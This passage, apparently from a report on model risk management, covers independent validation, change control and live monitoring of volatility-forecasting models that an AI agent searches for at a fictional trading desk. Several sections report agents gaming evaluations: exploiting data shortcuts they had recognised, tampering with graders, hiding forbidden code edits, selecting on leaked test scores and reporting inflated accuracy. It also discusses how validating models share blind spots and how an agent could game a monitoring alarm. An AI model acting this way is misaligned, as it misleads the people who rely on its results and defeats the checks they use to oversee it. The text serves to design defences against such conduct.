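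In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents take such shortcuts when they do not have to. They gave seven agents three artificial prediction tasks, each with a public test score to improve and a hidden test set on which the shortcut would not work. In the first task, many rows came from the same source, so an agent could look up a source's past values instead of predicting new ones. In the second, the public test rows had near-copies in the training data. The third had no pattern, so the honest result was 50% accuracy.

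Two language models assessed each final solution, and 57.1% of their verdicts were that it relied on the shortcut. The rate was 82.5% for shared sources, 72.5% for near-copies and 16.3% where there was nothing to predict. Across models, it ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often recorded no experiments, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. When a solution was judged to rely on the shortcut, the agent's own text usually showed that it had recognised the problem. An explicit warning against such shortcuts lowered the average rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and asking the agent to assess the validity of each experiment made no difference.

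A desk can accidentally train on near-copies of the validation targets. If the target were volatility over the next 20 days, the targets for two neighbouring days would have 19 days in common, so the last training targets would be very similar to the first validation targets. Leaving a gap of at least 20 days between training and validation prevents this overlap.

Other benchmarks report far lower rates, mostly because they count different things. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero on tasks where agents could skip checks or tamper with the code that evaluated them. *OWE-Bench* (2026), which covers long software projects, reports attempts to game the score in 38 of 2,912 runs by 14 models. For a forecasting desk, the greater danger is that an agent will use a pattern in the data that happens to be invalid. This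 looks much more like normal work than attacking the scoring program, which is an unusual step for an agent.

Vague instructions may add to the risk of gaming. *EvilGenie* (2025) found gaming far more common on ambiguous programming problems, though it included only nine of them. "Maximise the Sharpe ratio" is ambiguous if nobody has specified trading costs, borrowing fees or the price at which each order fills.

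Changing the agent's environment works much better than warning it. Thaman cut the rate of exploits by 87.7% with simple changes to the environment and no loss of task performance. In *OWE-Bench*, tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the grader ran its own clean copy of the code. One agent edited a program that collected its changes so that it would hide the forbidden ones, but this did not help its score. The desk can do the same by running the scoring program on a separate machine with its own copy of the prices.

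Gencay's agent could not use tomorrow's return, because it could only combine features from an approved list and tomorrow's return was not on it. But if a person approves a faulty feature, every candidate that uses it has the same fault, and the agent will probably favour those candidates because they score well.

Running the search on shuffled prices as a placebo can expose some of these faults before any money is at risk. The best of 200 independent candidates should then show a ratio of about 1.4. If the agent gets 3, it has either combined lucky candidates or found a flaw. On a second set of shuffled prices, the winner's high ratio will disappear if it came from luck but persist if it came from a flaw, such as a feature that contains tomorrow's return.

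## Independent validation of a model no person chose

A model can pass every test for whether its results are due to luck and still have tomorrow's price among its inputs, or forecast well in calm markets but badly in turbulent ones. The validator must find such faults. On the fictional desk, the validator must also decide whether the bank should use candidate 137, and for what, although nobody can fully explain why the model has its features and settings.

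### What the two US texts ask of a validator

The FDIC's version of SR 11-7 relied heavily on separating validators from developers. In SR 26-2, the FDIC and the other two agencies put more weight on the quality of the work.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who validates | People with no part in development or use and no stake in the verdict; developers may do some of the work under independent review | Objective experts with enough independence; rigour counts for more than organisational structure |
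| When | Before first use, in line with the risk, then a review at least once a year | Generally before first use, with an exception for circumstances such as an urgent business need; no fixed interval |
| What supports the design | Published research, sound industry practice and comparison with alternatives | Theory for some models; interpretability measures or benchmarking where these are more practical |
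| Response to serious faults | Tight constraints, a ban until the bank fixes them, or rejection | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment |

SR 26-2 changes the guidance on independence less than it seems to. SR 11-7 already treated independence as a way to get incentives right, and SR 26-2 still calls for "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity". The main difference is that a bank can now more easily defend a review by a capable modeller who works on another desk, outside a validation department.

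The exception for urgent needs matters more when an agent builds the models. SR 11-7 also allowed a bank to use a model before full validation, mainly where data were too scarce to validate it. Under SR 26-2, urgency alone can justify early use, as long as the bank considers the model's limitations, tells the relevant people about them and adds suitable controls. An agent can deliver a model overnight while a validator may need weeks, so a desk could call every new model urgent. A fair test of urgency is what the bank would lose by waiting. The desk can wait if the new model merely looks more profitable. If the old model has stopped working, the desk might start candidate 137 on a holding of $20 million instead of $100 million and calculate VaR another way.

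The newer text on conceptual soundness suits boosted trees better. No theory explains why 300 trees of depth four should forecast volatility, so comparing the model with a benchmark is more informative. Published research is also weaker evidence than it was, because a language model can find a paper to support almost any feature.

### The missing developer

Both texts assume that a model has a developer whose judgement a validator can question. Under SR 11-7, the validator checks that this judgement was well informed and carefully considered, and treats the developer as an important but not objective source of information.

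The head of the desk can explain the target, the data and why candidates are scored by Sharpe ratio. Nobody can explain why candidate 137 has 22 features instead of 15, except by pointing to its score and the agent's one-line reason. Asking the language model now would only produce a new explanation.

Automated selection also makes it less clear whom the validator should be independent of. The agent has no bonus at stake, but its brief was to maximise the Sharpe ratio, so the search served the desk's interest in trading profits. The validator should be independent of whoever wrote the brief, the scoring program and the list of approved features. A member of the validation team who helped write that list has in effect helped develop the model.

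An agent has one advantage over a human developer, which is that a validator can make it start again with different data and no memory of the project, as often as the budget allows. The validator can therefore carry out product validation, which examines the chosen model as if its origin were unknown, or process validation, which tests the search that produced it.

### Validating the product and validating the process

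Product validation is closer to what the US texts describe. It covers the model's code, inputs, forecasts and limitations, and it works the same way whether a person or an agent built the model. Only product validation can establish that the file the bank will run is correct. It misses facts about the selection, such as how many candidates the agent tried and whether anyone had already looked at the holdout data.

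The size of that gap depends on the fault. The language-model auditor that Luo and colleagues tested caught 32% of the projects that had selected results by their test scores when it had only the finished paper, and 67% with the logs and code. For projects where test data had leaked into training, the figures were 47% and 83%. A product validator can find many leaks because they are visible in the model's code and data. Evidence of selective reporting is mostly in the records of the other runs.

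In process validation, the validator runs the agent again under conditions where the right behaviour is known. Luo and colleagues did this with two research systems, which had to pick the best of five experiments. At first, the training, validation and test results all ranked the experiments in the same order. The researchers then reversed only the test results. A system that selected on validation results, as it should, would have kept its choice. Instead, Agent Laboratory went from picking the top-ranked experiment in 78.5% of trials to 43.5%. The AI Scientist v2 went from 82% to 31.5%, and in 49% of trials it picked the experiment with the worst validation results, which it had never done before the reversal. Inspecting a winning model could not have revealed this. The desk's validator could run a similar test by leaving a file of false holdout scores where the agent might find it, and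 checking whether the agent's choices follow them.

Another useful test is to change the brief slightly. Luo and colleagues gave Agent Laboratory two equally valid accuracy measures. When one was listed first, the agent reported only that measure in all 20 runs, but when the other was first, it reported both in 17 of 20. The validator could similarly swap the order of the Sharpe ratio and the VaR score in the brief and check whether the agent still ranks the candidates the same way.

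Synthetic data allow a stronger test because the validator knows the correct answer. In Luo and colleagues' tests with deliberately mislabelled data, where legitimate accuracy should not have been much above 80%, The AI Scientist v2 reported 97% or more in four of 20 runs, partly because it had cut down the data or invented its own. For the desk, the validator could simulate prices with a known volatility on each day. True volatility can't be observed in real markets, but with simulated prices the validator can measure how far the winner's forecasts are from it, and whether an agent seeking a high Sharpe ratio tends to accept poor volatility forecasts. The placebo searches described earlier, which use shuffled prices with no signal, measure how well the agent can do by luck.

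Process validation tests the agent's habits, and these say little about one particular model. A careful search can return a model with a coding error, and a careless one can stumble on a good model. Reruns also vary, as *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out, so a few clean ones prove little. If a fault occurs independently in each run with the same probability, $n$ clean runs give a 95% upper bound on that probability of

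$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, uses this formula to show that small trials establish little. Twelve cases without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 22%, and lowering that bound to 1% takes 299 such cases. For the desk, that would mean 299 searches and 59,800 backtests.

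A bank needs product validation for every model. Process validation makes the most sense for an agent the bank plans to use repeatedly, because one set of tests can inform many approvals, at least until the vendor changes the agent's language model.

### The validator's steps

For candidate 137, the work might go as follows. The results are invented, like the desk.

1. Rebuild the model from the record. The validator retrains it from the stored code, data and random seed and checks that the forecasts match. The same code would repeat the same mistakes, so the validator also programs the 22 features again from their descriptions.
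2. Challenge the features and data. For each feature, the validator deletes everything dated after the moment of the forecast and recalculates. If the value changes, the feature contains future information. The full-day volume feature that AQuA's reviewing agent approved would have failed immediately. The validator also asks the desk for an economic reason for each feature and checks that the data represent the stocks it will trade.
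3. Compare the model with a simple benchmark. The validator replaces the trees' volatility forecast with the standard deviation of the last 60 days' returns. The benchmark's average VaR score is $31,000, against $34,000 for candidate 137. Lower is better, so the trees forecast risk worse than a one-line formula.
4. Test stability across market periods. The validator sorts the 1,000 days by volatility over the preceding 60 days. Losses exceeded VaR on 14 days, which is unremarkable for a model that should have about ten, but 11 of those days were in the most turbulent quarter. The "99%" VaR covered less than 96% of days in such markets.
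5. Rerun the search. The validator gives the agent the same brief and data ten more times and compares the winners' forecasts. For one day they range from 0.8% to 1.4%, so the desk would have held anything from $125 million to $71 million of stock depending on which search it happened to keep. The desk may not adopt any of these ten winners, because the runs are only for measurement.
6. Write the limits on use. These cover the permitted purposes, the largest holding, the market conditions the validator tested and the findings that would suspend the model.

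In the fourth step, the validator sorts days by earlier volatility because sorting by volatility on the day itself would automatically put large losses in the turbulent group, and even a good model would seem to fail there.

Boosted trees need two more checks, which follow from SR 11-7's advice to test small changes and extreme values. A tree's forecast moves in steps, so a tiny change in one feature can push a stock across a threshold. If the forecast jumps from 1% to 1.3%, the desk sells $23 million of stock even though the feature barely changed. Trees also can't extend a trend beyond their training data. If the highest volatility in that data was 3%, their forecast will stay near 3% in a crash that takes true volatility to 5%. The desk would hold $33 million of stock and report a 99% VaR of $2.33 million, when the correct figure under its own assumptions would be about $3.9 million.

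Given these results, the validator should reject candidate 137 for calculating VaR. It performed worse than the benchmark and failed in turbulent markets, when the desk needs VaR most. The desk could perhaps still use it for trading with a small position limit while new data accumulate, since SR 11-7 allowed the use of a deficient model under very tight constraints.

A feature that contains future information would be grounds for rejecting the model altogether. Suppose one feature uses closing prices that arrive after the forecast, and the Sharpe ratio falls from 1.6 to 0.4 without that feature. The desk can't just switch to the runner-up, because inflated scores guided the agent's search from the first candidate that used the feature onward. The desk has to correct the feature and run the search again.

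The desk should not paste the rejection report into the agent's next brief, or the validator's tests will become part of the search.

### What feature attributions can establish

Candidate 137 has 300 trees with up to 16 end points each, or as many as 4,800 in total. A person can follow one tree from top to bottom but can't hold them all in mind. SR 26-2 mentions interpretability measures for such cases, and the best-known is SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. It divides each forecast among the features:

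$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_{22}$$

Here $\phi_0$ is the average forecast and each other term is one feature's contribution on that day. If the average volatility forecast is 1.1% and today's is 1.5%, recent volatility might contribute 0.3 points of the difference, trading volume 0.15 and everything else −0.05. Averaging the size of each feature's contributions over many days ranks the features.

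Such a ranking helps a validator decide what to investigate. A feature that dominates for no obvious reason may contain future data, and a model whose volatility forecast falls when recent volatility rises probably has a fault. But SHAP describes what a model responds to, whether or not the model is right. It also can't show whether a feature causes volatility or why the agent included it.

Feature rankings can also change when nothing important about the model has. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 boosted-tree models on the same 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random seed. The models were about equally good at predicting default. The most important of the 79 features ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four, but one feature in the middle of the list had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. An overall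 measure of agreement was still 0.98 out of 1, because features that always rank near the top or bottom dominate it. A validator can rely on the first few features in such a list but can infer little from the order of those in the middle. The study covers one dataset, and credit data are probably more stable than daily stock returns.

The explanation of a model's forecasts can change even when the forecasts barely do, mainly because features are correlated. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) describe how this happens in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*. Suppose a model's features include volatility over the last 20 days and over the last 30, which are nearly the same. The first tree has to split on one of them, and a trivial numerical difference decides which. The errors left for later trees to fit then slightly favour the feature already used. Over hundreds of trees, that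 feature gets most of the credit. Adding more trees makes the problem worse.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no method can avoid this completely. With correlated features, two equally good models can rank the same pair in opposite orders. A method must then report a different order for each model, be wrong about one of them, or declare a tie. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Their remedy is to train at least 25 models independently and average the attributions, which makes reversals rare but produces ties between equivalent features. For the desk, this average would describe the group of models and not candidate 137, the one that will set its positions. A simpler approach is to add up the contributions of closely related features and report, for example, one figure for recent volatility.

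The type of model also affects which features an explanation ranks highest. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), which used transport data, compared the top five features in different models on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (full overlap). The overlap averaged 0.80 between retrained boosted trees of the same kind, but only 0.44 between different types of model. An agent that picks the type of model therefore partly determines the explanation the bank will later give an examiner.

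Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) list similar weaknesses in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements. Explanations can be inaccurate or unstable, may not hold for other data, and can mislead while sounding plausible. There is also no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. They suggest that supervisors could ask for several explanation methods together, and for evidence that a complex model beats simpler ones in various scenarios.

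They also suggest that supervisors could accept a model that falls slightly short of explainability requirements if it performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. The bank would then need safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and automatic cut-offs. For capital models, supervisors could limit the exposures covered or set a higher minimum for the result. Although these are only proposals, they are a sensible standard for boosted trees. Candidate 137 would not qualify as a VaR model because it forecast risk worse than the 60-day formula.

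### Validation done with language models

A bank that uses an agent to produce models quickly will be tempted to use another agent to validate them. There is some evidence that language models can find faults. Luo and colleagues' auditor, a small model from 2025, caught 78% of the faulty projects when it had full records, but it also flagged 30% of the sound ones. Half of the projects in their test were faulty. If only one model in ten were faulty, the auditor would flag about 35 models in every hundred, of which only eight would be faulty, and it would miss two other faulty ones. Newer auditors are probably better, but any bank that relies on one should measure both error rates on its own cases.

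The bank should also check that the language model adds something to ordinary tests. Ahmadi Achachlouei built six versions of an artificial credit scorecard containing five faults. A fixed set of automatic tests reported three of them. In one of the two faults they missed, the developer's note described the model's accuracy as acceptable, but one group of customers had 45 defaults where the model predicted 20. A scripted assistant that only repeated the test results got credit for three faults without discovering any, so the paper proposes counting only faults that the automatic tests miss. No real agent has yet gone through this evaluation.

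The cost may also be higher than it seems, because people must check what the assistant writes. Ahmadi Achachlouei calculates the hours that it must save on each validation as

$$h^{*} = \frac{C/N + c}{r}$$

where $C$ is the fixed cost, $N$ the number of validations, $c$ the extra cost of each one, excluding labour, and $r$ the hourly cost of staff. With a fixed cost of $100,000, $100 per validation and staff at $150 an hour, the assistant has to save 14 hours on each of 50 validations, or 67 hours on each of ten.

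A second language model can also share the first one's blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially accurate models and those from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models improve. Using a different vendor's model for validation may therefore not help much.

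Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open-weight models that judged whether simple claims were true. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both accept it with probability

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose the selection agent and the validating model each miss 20% of faulty features. If their errors were independent, they would both miss 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, the average Gorbett and colleagues found within model families using one method of reading the models' internal activity, they would both miss 9.8%. With 0.26, the average across families, they would both miss 8.2%. Halving the validating model's error rate to 10% would lower the joint rate to 6.3%, even with the 0.36 correlation. In the experiment,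 pairing models from different families lowered joint acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method of reading the models, joint acceptance rose slightly. A bank should therefore choose the validating model mainly for its accuracy. Adding more models is not a good substitute, since Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading models together provide only about as much independent information as two votes.

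Their experiments used short factual claims, which are much simpler than a review of trading code. They also describe a check that needs no known answers. The bank asks the model separately whether a feature uses only data available at the time of the forecast and whether it uses later data. If the model answers yes to both, one answer must be wrong. The check misses a model that gets both questions wrong, because its answers are still consistent.

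Asking the selection agent to review its own work is worse still. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that when models could correct an error from an outside source, they failed to correct the same error in their own output 64.5% of the time on average. If a bank must use the same language model for selection and review, it should start a new session for the review and present the code as someone else's work. It should also withhold the agent's stated reasons at first, since a plausible description alone seems to have misled AQuA's reviewer.

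Deleting future data and recalculating a feature exposes that error every time, without relying on a language model's judgement. The bank should run such tests first, then use a language model to look for problems they can't cover, such as a mismatch between the model's stated purpose and its score. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) argues that language models used as judges in finance should be "controlled, auditable, and subordinate to the validation objective". Ahmadi Achachlouei proposes letting agents suggest tests and draft findings but never waive a test or approve a model. This is consistent with SR 26-2, under which effective challenge comes from individuals with the standing to change how the bank uses a model.

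### Agents from vendors

The bank may have bought the selection agent from a vendor that won't disclose the agent's code. If the agent outputs candidate 137 as a file with its features and settings, the validator can still run nearly all the product tests. If the vendor keeps the model on its own servers and sends only forecasts, the validator can't rebuild the model or check its features for future data. SR 11-7 advised banks in this position to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking, and to ask the vendor for development evidence, test results and known limitations. SR 26-2 still calls for a bank to understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance.

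Other regulators differ on how much a bank must understand its models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that Japan's guidelines accept that validation may have to use the best available information, while under the United Arab Emirates' guidelines a model the firm doesn't fully understand is not fit for purpose. They also cite a 2024 survey in which half of UK firms only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

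The bank can validate the process without the vendor's code. It can send the agent shuffled or simulated prices without saying that they are a test, then compare the results with what it knows about the data. It can also change the order of the metrics or repeat the same request. The number of trials is harder to check. The vendor may have developed its agent on the same years of US stock prices, or run thousands of candidates on its own servers and returned 200 of them. The bank could ask for a complete log, but it has no independent job count to compare it with.

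The safest evidence comes from prices that did not exist when the vendor delivered the model. The bank can store the model file, or the forecasts if it never receives the file, and compare the forecasts with returns after the delivery date. A year of these comparisons tests the volatility forecast much better than it tests the Sharpe ratio.

The bank also needs a plan for losing the vendor, which was part of the SR 11-7 guidance but isn't mentioned in SR 26-2. If the vendor closes or withdraws the agent, the bank can keep running a boosted-tree file it holds, but it can't repeat the search. If it receives only forecasts, it loses its position sizing and VaR on the same day, so it should keep the 60-day benchmark ready as a replacement.

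## Controlling retuning and replacement after approval

A validator approves one version of a model, but an agent can change the model the same night. Suppose the bank rejects candidate 137 for VaR but lets the desk trade with it at a fifth of the planned size. The desk aims for a daily standard deviation of $200,000, so it holds about $20 million of stock when the model forecasts daily volatility of 1%, and it may never hold more than $25 million. The bank calculates VaR with the 60-day benchmark formula. The agent keeps running so that it can retune the model, where retuning means any later change to the model's settings, features or type.

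Retuning can change a model so much that it is no longer the one the validator approved. A practical test is whether the validation report still describes the model in use. If the validator would have to repeat the main tests to find out, the bank has a new model, even if its inventory still lists the old one.

### Changes under SR 11-7 and SR 26-2

Under SR 11-7, banks were expected to review every model at least once a year. The OCC and the Federal Reserve allowed that review to simply confirm earlier validation work, and they covered changes between reviews in separate clauses. SR 26-2 contains less guidance on each of these points.

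| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Review at least once a year; full validation at some fixed interval as good practice | No interval; timing depends on purpose, method, data limits and the frequency and scope of changes |
| Recalibration | Independent review, with a preference for conservative results | A possible response to poor performance; no separate review mentioned |
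| Material changes and redevelopment | Validation before use | No separate clause |
| Old version against new | A test of both against actual outcomes | No mention |
| Model code | Changes only by approved people, with a log of every change | No mention |
| Results outside the bank's thresholds | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "is warranted" | The same steps "may be warranted" |

A yearly review suits a model that stays the same between reviews. If the agent refits the model after every trading day, the reviewer sees one of about 252 versions from that year, and that version may have been in use for only a day. The clause on material changes was the more useful control because it applied whenever a change happened.

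In SR 26-2, the FDIC and the other agencies made the frequency and scope of changes a factor in when and how a bank validates a model, but did not say whether frequent changes call for more validation or less. Frequent changes are a reason to validate more often, but they also make it impractical to fully validate each version, and the same list of factors includes "practical constraints". A bank could cite the same sentence to defend either policy, so its own written rules for changes matter more than they did under SR 11-7.

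### Three classes of change

Neither US text contains a scale of changes, but a bank can build one with three classes. The agent may make some changes automatically, within limits that the validator approved in advance. Others need a review by someone outside the desk, and the rest need full validation. For the desk, the boundaries might look like this:

| Change | What it needs | What the record holds |
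|---|---|---|
| Refit the same 300 trees, with depth 4 and the same 22 features, on the latest 1,000 days | Automatic checks: average forecast within 2% of the previous version and 10% of the last validated one | Hashes of the data and of both model files, random seed, result of each check |
| Replace one feature with another from the approved list, or change the depth to 3 or 5 | Review | The same, plus the reason, every alternative tried, the test for future data, a comparison of both versions and the reviewer's name |
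| Change a third feature since the last validation, or use a new data source | Full validation | A new validation report, with the history of changes since the last one |
| Switch to a neural network, forecast a different quantity or use the forecast for VaR | Full validation as a new model | A new inventory entry, search plan, trial log and validation report |
| Move to a new version of the agent's language model, or give the agent wider permissions | Review, including a repeat of some process tests | Old and new versions or permissions, test results and the approver's name |

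The first two rows differ in whether the agent made a choice. A refit with a fixed seed has only one possible result, so it involves no choice. If the agent refits the trees in ten ways and keeps the best, it has searched ten candidates, and the desk should log and review that as a search even if all ten were within the limits.

The automatic class is the hardest to reconcile with SR 11-7, which called for independent review of recalibrations and made no exception for small ones. A bank's best argument would have been that the validator had reviewed and approved the refitting procedure, including its limits and checks, and that each refit only carried out that procedure. This reading is reasonable as long as the procedure leaves no room for judgment. SR 26-2 has no equivalent clause on recalibrations. British, Canadian and euro-area supervisors all accept that some models recalibrate automatically,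 though the ECB does not allow material changes to be installed automatically.

For changes that require review, SR 11-7 already included parallel outcomes analysis, which compares the model before and after the change. The PRA also expects this comparison. If the adjusted model does not outperform the original, it probably needs more work before it is used.

The test is sound but slow. Suppose the old volatility forecast is always 10% too low and the new one is exactly right. With normal returns, the desk would need about 520 trading days, or two years, for an even chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level. If the old forecast were 20% too low, it would need about 127 days. A month-long parallel run is therefore too short to confirm a modest improvement, though it can catch a severe failure. The reviewer has to rely mainly on the reason for the change, the test for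 future data and the number of alternatives the agent tried.

Agents also replace models too readily. If the agent compares the current model with 200 challengers on recent data, and all 201 are equally good, the current model has a 1 in 201 chance of coming first. An agent that always installs the top-ranked model will almost certainly replace the current one without improving the forecasts. The desk should require a challenger to beat the current model by a margin set in advance, on data from days after the agent finished building the challenger.

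Anyone responsible for the model should be able to restore the last validated version immediately, without review, and explain why afterwards.

### How permitted changes add up

Limiting the size of each change doesn't limit the cumulative change. Suppose the desk refits once a week, and each refit lowers the volatility forecast by 1%. Every refit passes the 2% check, but after 26 weeks the forecast is 23% lower than the validated model's would be on the same data ($0.99^{26} \approx 0.77$). If the validated model's forecast would produce a $20 million stock position, the current model's would produce a $26 million one, and only the $25 million limit would prevent it.

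This can happen even if the agent does nothing wrong. Each refit uses the latest 1,000 days, so every week five new days enter and the five oldest leave. In a long calm period, the turbulent days gradually drop out, and the trees are refitted without them. In SR 11-7, the OCC and the Federal Reserve similarly described validation as an important check in benign conditions, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic.

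To catch the drift, the bank keeps an unaltered copy of the last validated version and compares every new version with it:

1. The validator picks a fixed set of reference days, including turbulent ones, and stores the inputs for each.
2. After each change, a program outside the agent's control runs the new version and the validated version on those inputs.
3. The program calculates the average distance between the two sets of forecasts.
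4. If the distance exceeds 0.10, the program refuses to install the new version and alerts the validator.

With $M$ reference days and inputs $x_j$ for day $j$, the distance can be

$$D = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left|\ln\frac{\hat\sigma_{\text{new}}(x_j)}{\hat\sigma_{\text{validated}}(x_j)}\right|$$

For small differences, $D$ is close to the average percentage gap. In the example, it grows by about 0.01 a week and passes 0.10 in the tenth week, when the desk's holding is about 11% too large, before the excess reaches 30%. Both versions receive the same inputs, so a change in the market can't be mistaken for a change in the model.

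The absolute value matters because forecasts could become 15% too high on calm days and 15% too low on turbulent ones, and these errors might nearly cancel out in a plain average. The desk should also report $D$ for the turbulent days alone, when candidate 137 did worst in validation.

Only a full validation should reset the baseline for comparison. If a review could make the latest version the new baseline, reviewers could approve ten successive 9% reductions in the forecast, leaving it 61% lower ($0.91^{10} \approx 0.39$) without any comparison exceeding the limit. Similarly, if reviewers approve feature replacements one at a time without tracking the total, the model can lose all 22 of its original features and still have the same inventory entry.

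$D$ measures how far the validator's evidence has stopped applying to the model in use, so a large $D$ is a reason to collect new evidence even when the change looks like an improvement. It doesn't prove that the new version is worse. The validated copy gets older every week, and after a real change in the market the refitted model may well be better.

### Monitoring the live model

A model that never changes can still become unsuitable when the market changes, so $D$ can stay at zero while the model fails. Both US texts say a bank should watch for this. In SR 26-2, the FDIC and the other agencies describe monitoring as checking whether a model performs as expected when products, exposures, clients, data or market conditions change. They leave the response to the bank's policy on deteriorating models. SR 11-7 gave more detail on method, including checks on inputs and code, comparison with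 benchmarks, and records of how often users overrode the model.

On each trading day, the desk's monitoring might run as follows:

1. Before the market opens, a program counts how many of the 22 features are outside the range they had in the validator's data. The trees' forecasts are least reliable there.
2. The program stores three forecasts with a time stamp, one each from the live model, the validated version and the 60-day benchmark. Nobody can then revise a forecast once the day's return is known.
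3. It compares the live forecast with the benchmark. If the live forecast is less than 80% of the benchmark, the desk sizes its positions with the benchmark that day.
4. After the close, it divides the portfolio's return by each forecast and squares the result.
5. It averages the squares over the latest 60 days and compares the averages with the thresholds.
6. It records every case where a trader changed the position that the model asked for.

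A standard statistic for drift in inputs works badly here. The population stability index, common in credit scoring, sorts a feature's past values into bins and compares the share of past values in each bin, $q_i$, with the share of recent values, $p_i$:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

By a common rule of thumb, an index value above 0.1 is a warning. But with ten bins, 1,000 past days and 60 recent ones, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.16 even if the days were independent. Volatility stays high or low for weeks, so the days are not independent, and almost any 60-day period looks different from the previous four years. The desk can use the index to decide what to investigate, but it would constantly suspend the model if it treated 0.1 as a limit.

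The comparison with the benchmark has become more informative since the bank began using separate forecasts for trading and VaR. When it used one forecast for both, that forecast's errors cancelled out of the reported VaR. Now, if the trees forecast 0.8% and the benchmark forecasts 1%, the desk holds $25 million and reports a VaR of $582,500, up from the $466,000 it would report if the two agreed.

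SR 11-7 treated a gap between a model and its benchmark as a reason to investigate, not proof of error, because the benchmark is only another prediction. The OCC and the Federal Reserve also warned against taking too much comfort from a close match. On this desk, the trees and the 60-day formula both rely on past prices, so both will react late to a sudden crash.

The 2011 text treated a high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improve results, as a sign that the model needs revision. If traders get better results by reducing the position before every central bank announcement, the model probably lacks a feature. The agent should not receive the overrides as targets to imitate, at least until someone has checked that the improvement wasn't luck.

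### One threshold in numbers

If the volatility forecast is right, the squared ratios from the fourth step average 1. If true volatility is 25% higher than forecast, they average 1.25², or about 1.56. When the forecast is right and daily returns are independent and normally distributed, the sum of the squared ratios over 60 days follows a chi-squared distribution with 60 degrees of freedom, which exceeds 88.4 1% of the time. A threshold of 88.4/60, or 1.47, for the 60-day average therefore has a false-alarm rate of 1% per test. The desk could suspend the model at 1.47 and use 1.30 as an earlier warning.

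| True volatility compared with the forecast | Chance of a warning (above 1.30) | Chance of suspension (above 1.47) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6% | 1% |
| 10% higher | 32% | 12% |
| 25% higher | 82% | 60% |
| 50% higher | More than 99% | 98% |

The test detects large errors within about three months and mostly misses small ones. A lower threshold would catch more small errors but raise more false alarms. The desk can use a fairly low threshold because a false alarm only means using the 60-day formula for a few weeks, and that formula forecast risk better than candidate 137 during validation.

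The 1% chance of a false alarm applies to a single test. Four tests a year on separate 60-day periods have about a 4% chance of at least one false alarm. If the program tests the latest 60 days every night, as in the steps above, the chance rises to about 15% to 20% a year, because the average has many more chances to cross the threshold. Nightly testing is still worthwhile because waiting until the end of the quarter could leave a bad forecast in use for another two months.

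Real returns also have more extreme days than a normal distribution. If the ratios have a kurtosis of 6 instead of 3, the false-alarm rate of a single test rises from 1% to roughly 5%. The desk should therefore start with the chi-squared figure and set the final threshold from the ratios in its own validation data.

If an agent replaces the model every night, no version is in use for 60 days, so a program that restarts the average with each version will never raise an alarm. The average has to follow the forecasts the desk actually used, whichever version produced them. The agent also must not be able to alter the average. Otherwise, an agent told to clear an alarm could try configurations until one fits the last 60 days, which would stop the alarm without improving the next forecast.

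### The fallback and the power to suspend

When the average crosses the suspension threshold, the desk still needs a forecast for the next morning. The Federal Reserve's 2011 letter listed restricting a model's use and relying on other models among the ways senior managers could respond to its limitations. The right response depends on why the average crossed the threshold, which the three stored forecasts help to identify.

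| Live model | Validated version | Benchmark | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Good | Good | A change since validation | Restore the validated version and suspend the agent |
| Poor | Poor | Good | The trees no longer suit the market | Use the benchmark and start a new search |
| Poor | Poor | Poor | A sudden rise in volatility | Cut the position until the forecasts catch up |

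Each pattern can also arise by chance, so the desk should choose a response it can reverse. It should also practise trading on its fallback for a day, because otherwise it may discover during a crisis that the fallback's data feed stopped months ago.

The bank can suspend the agent without suspending the model by withdrawing the agent's permission to submit changes. The last installed version of the model keeps running. This causes little disruption, so the bank can let any of the desk, the risk department and the monitoring program do it. Only someone outside the desk who has read the reason for the suspension should be able to restart the agent.

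SR 11-7 gave control staff the authority to restrict a model's use and to grant temporary exceptions to normal validation, with deadlines and limits on use. SR 26-2 has no equivalent sentence, though effective challenge still requires people with the standing to bring about change. The bank can't rely on either text for the power to switch off the agent itself. The 2026 guidance excludes agentic AI and leaves the controls to the bank, so that power has to come from the bank's own policy, which should preferably name the people who hold it.

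### JPMorgan's interim change

In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase changed the VaR model for its chief investment office, a unit that invested the bank's own money. The unit then lost billions of dollars on credit derivatives, and the bank reversed the change by May. According to *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn't Require Prior Disclosure*, a press report reposted by Better Markets, the change received much of the blame for worsening the losses.

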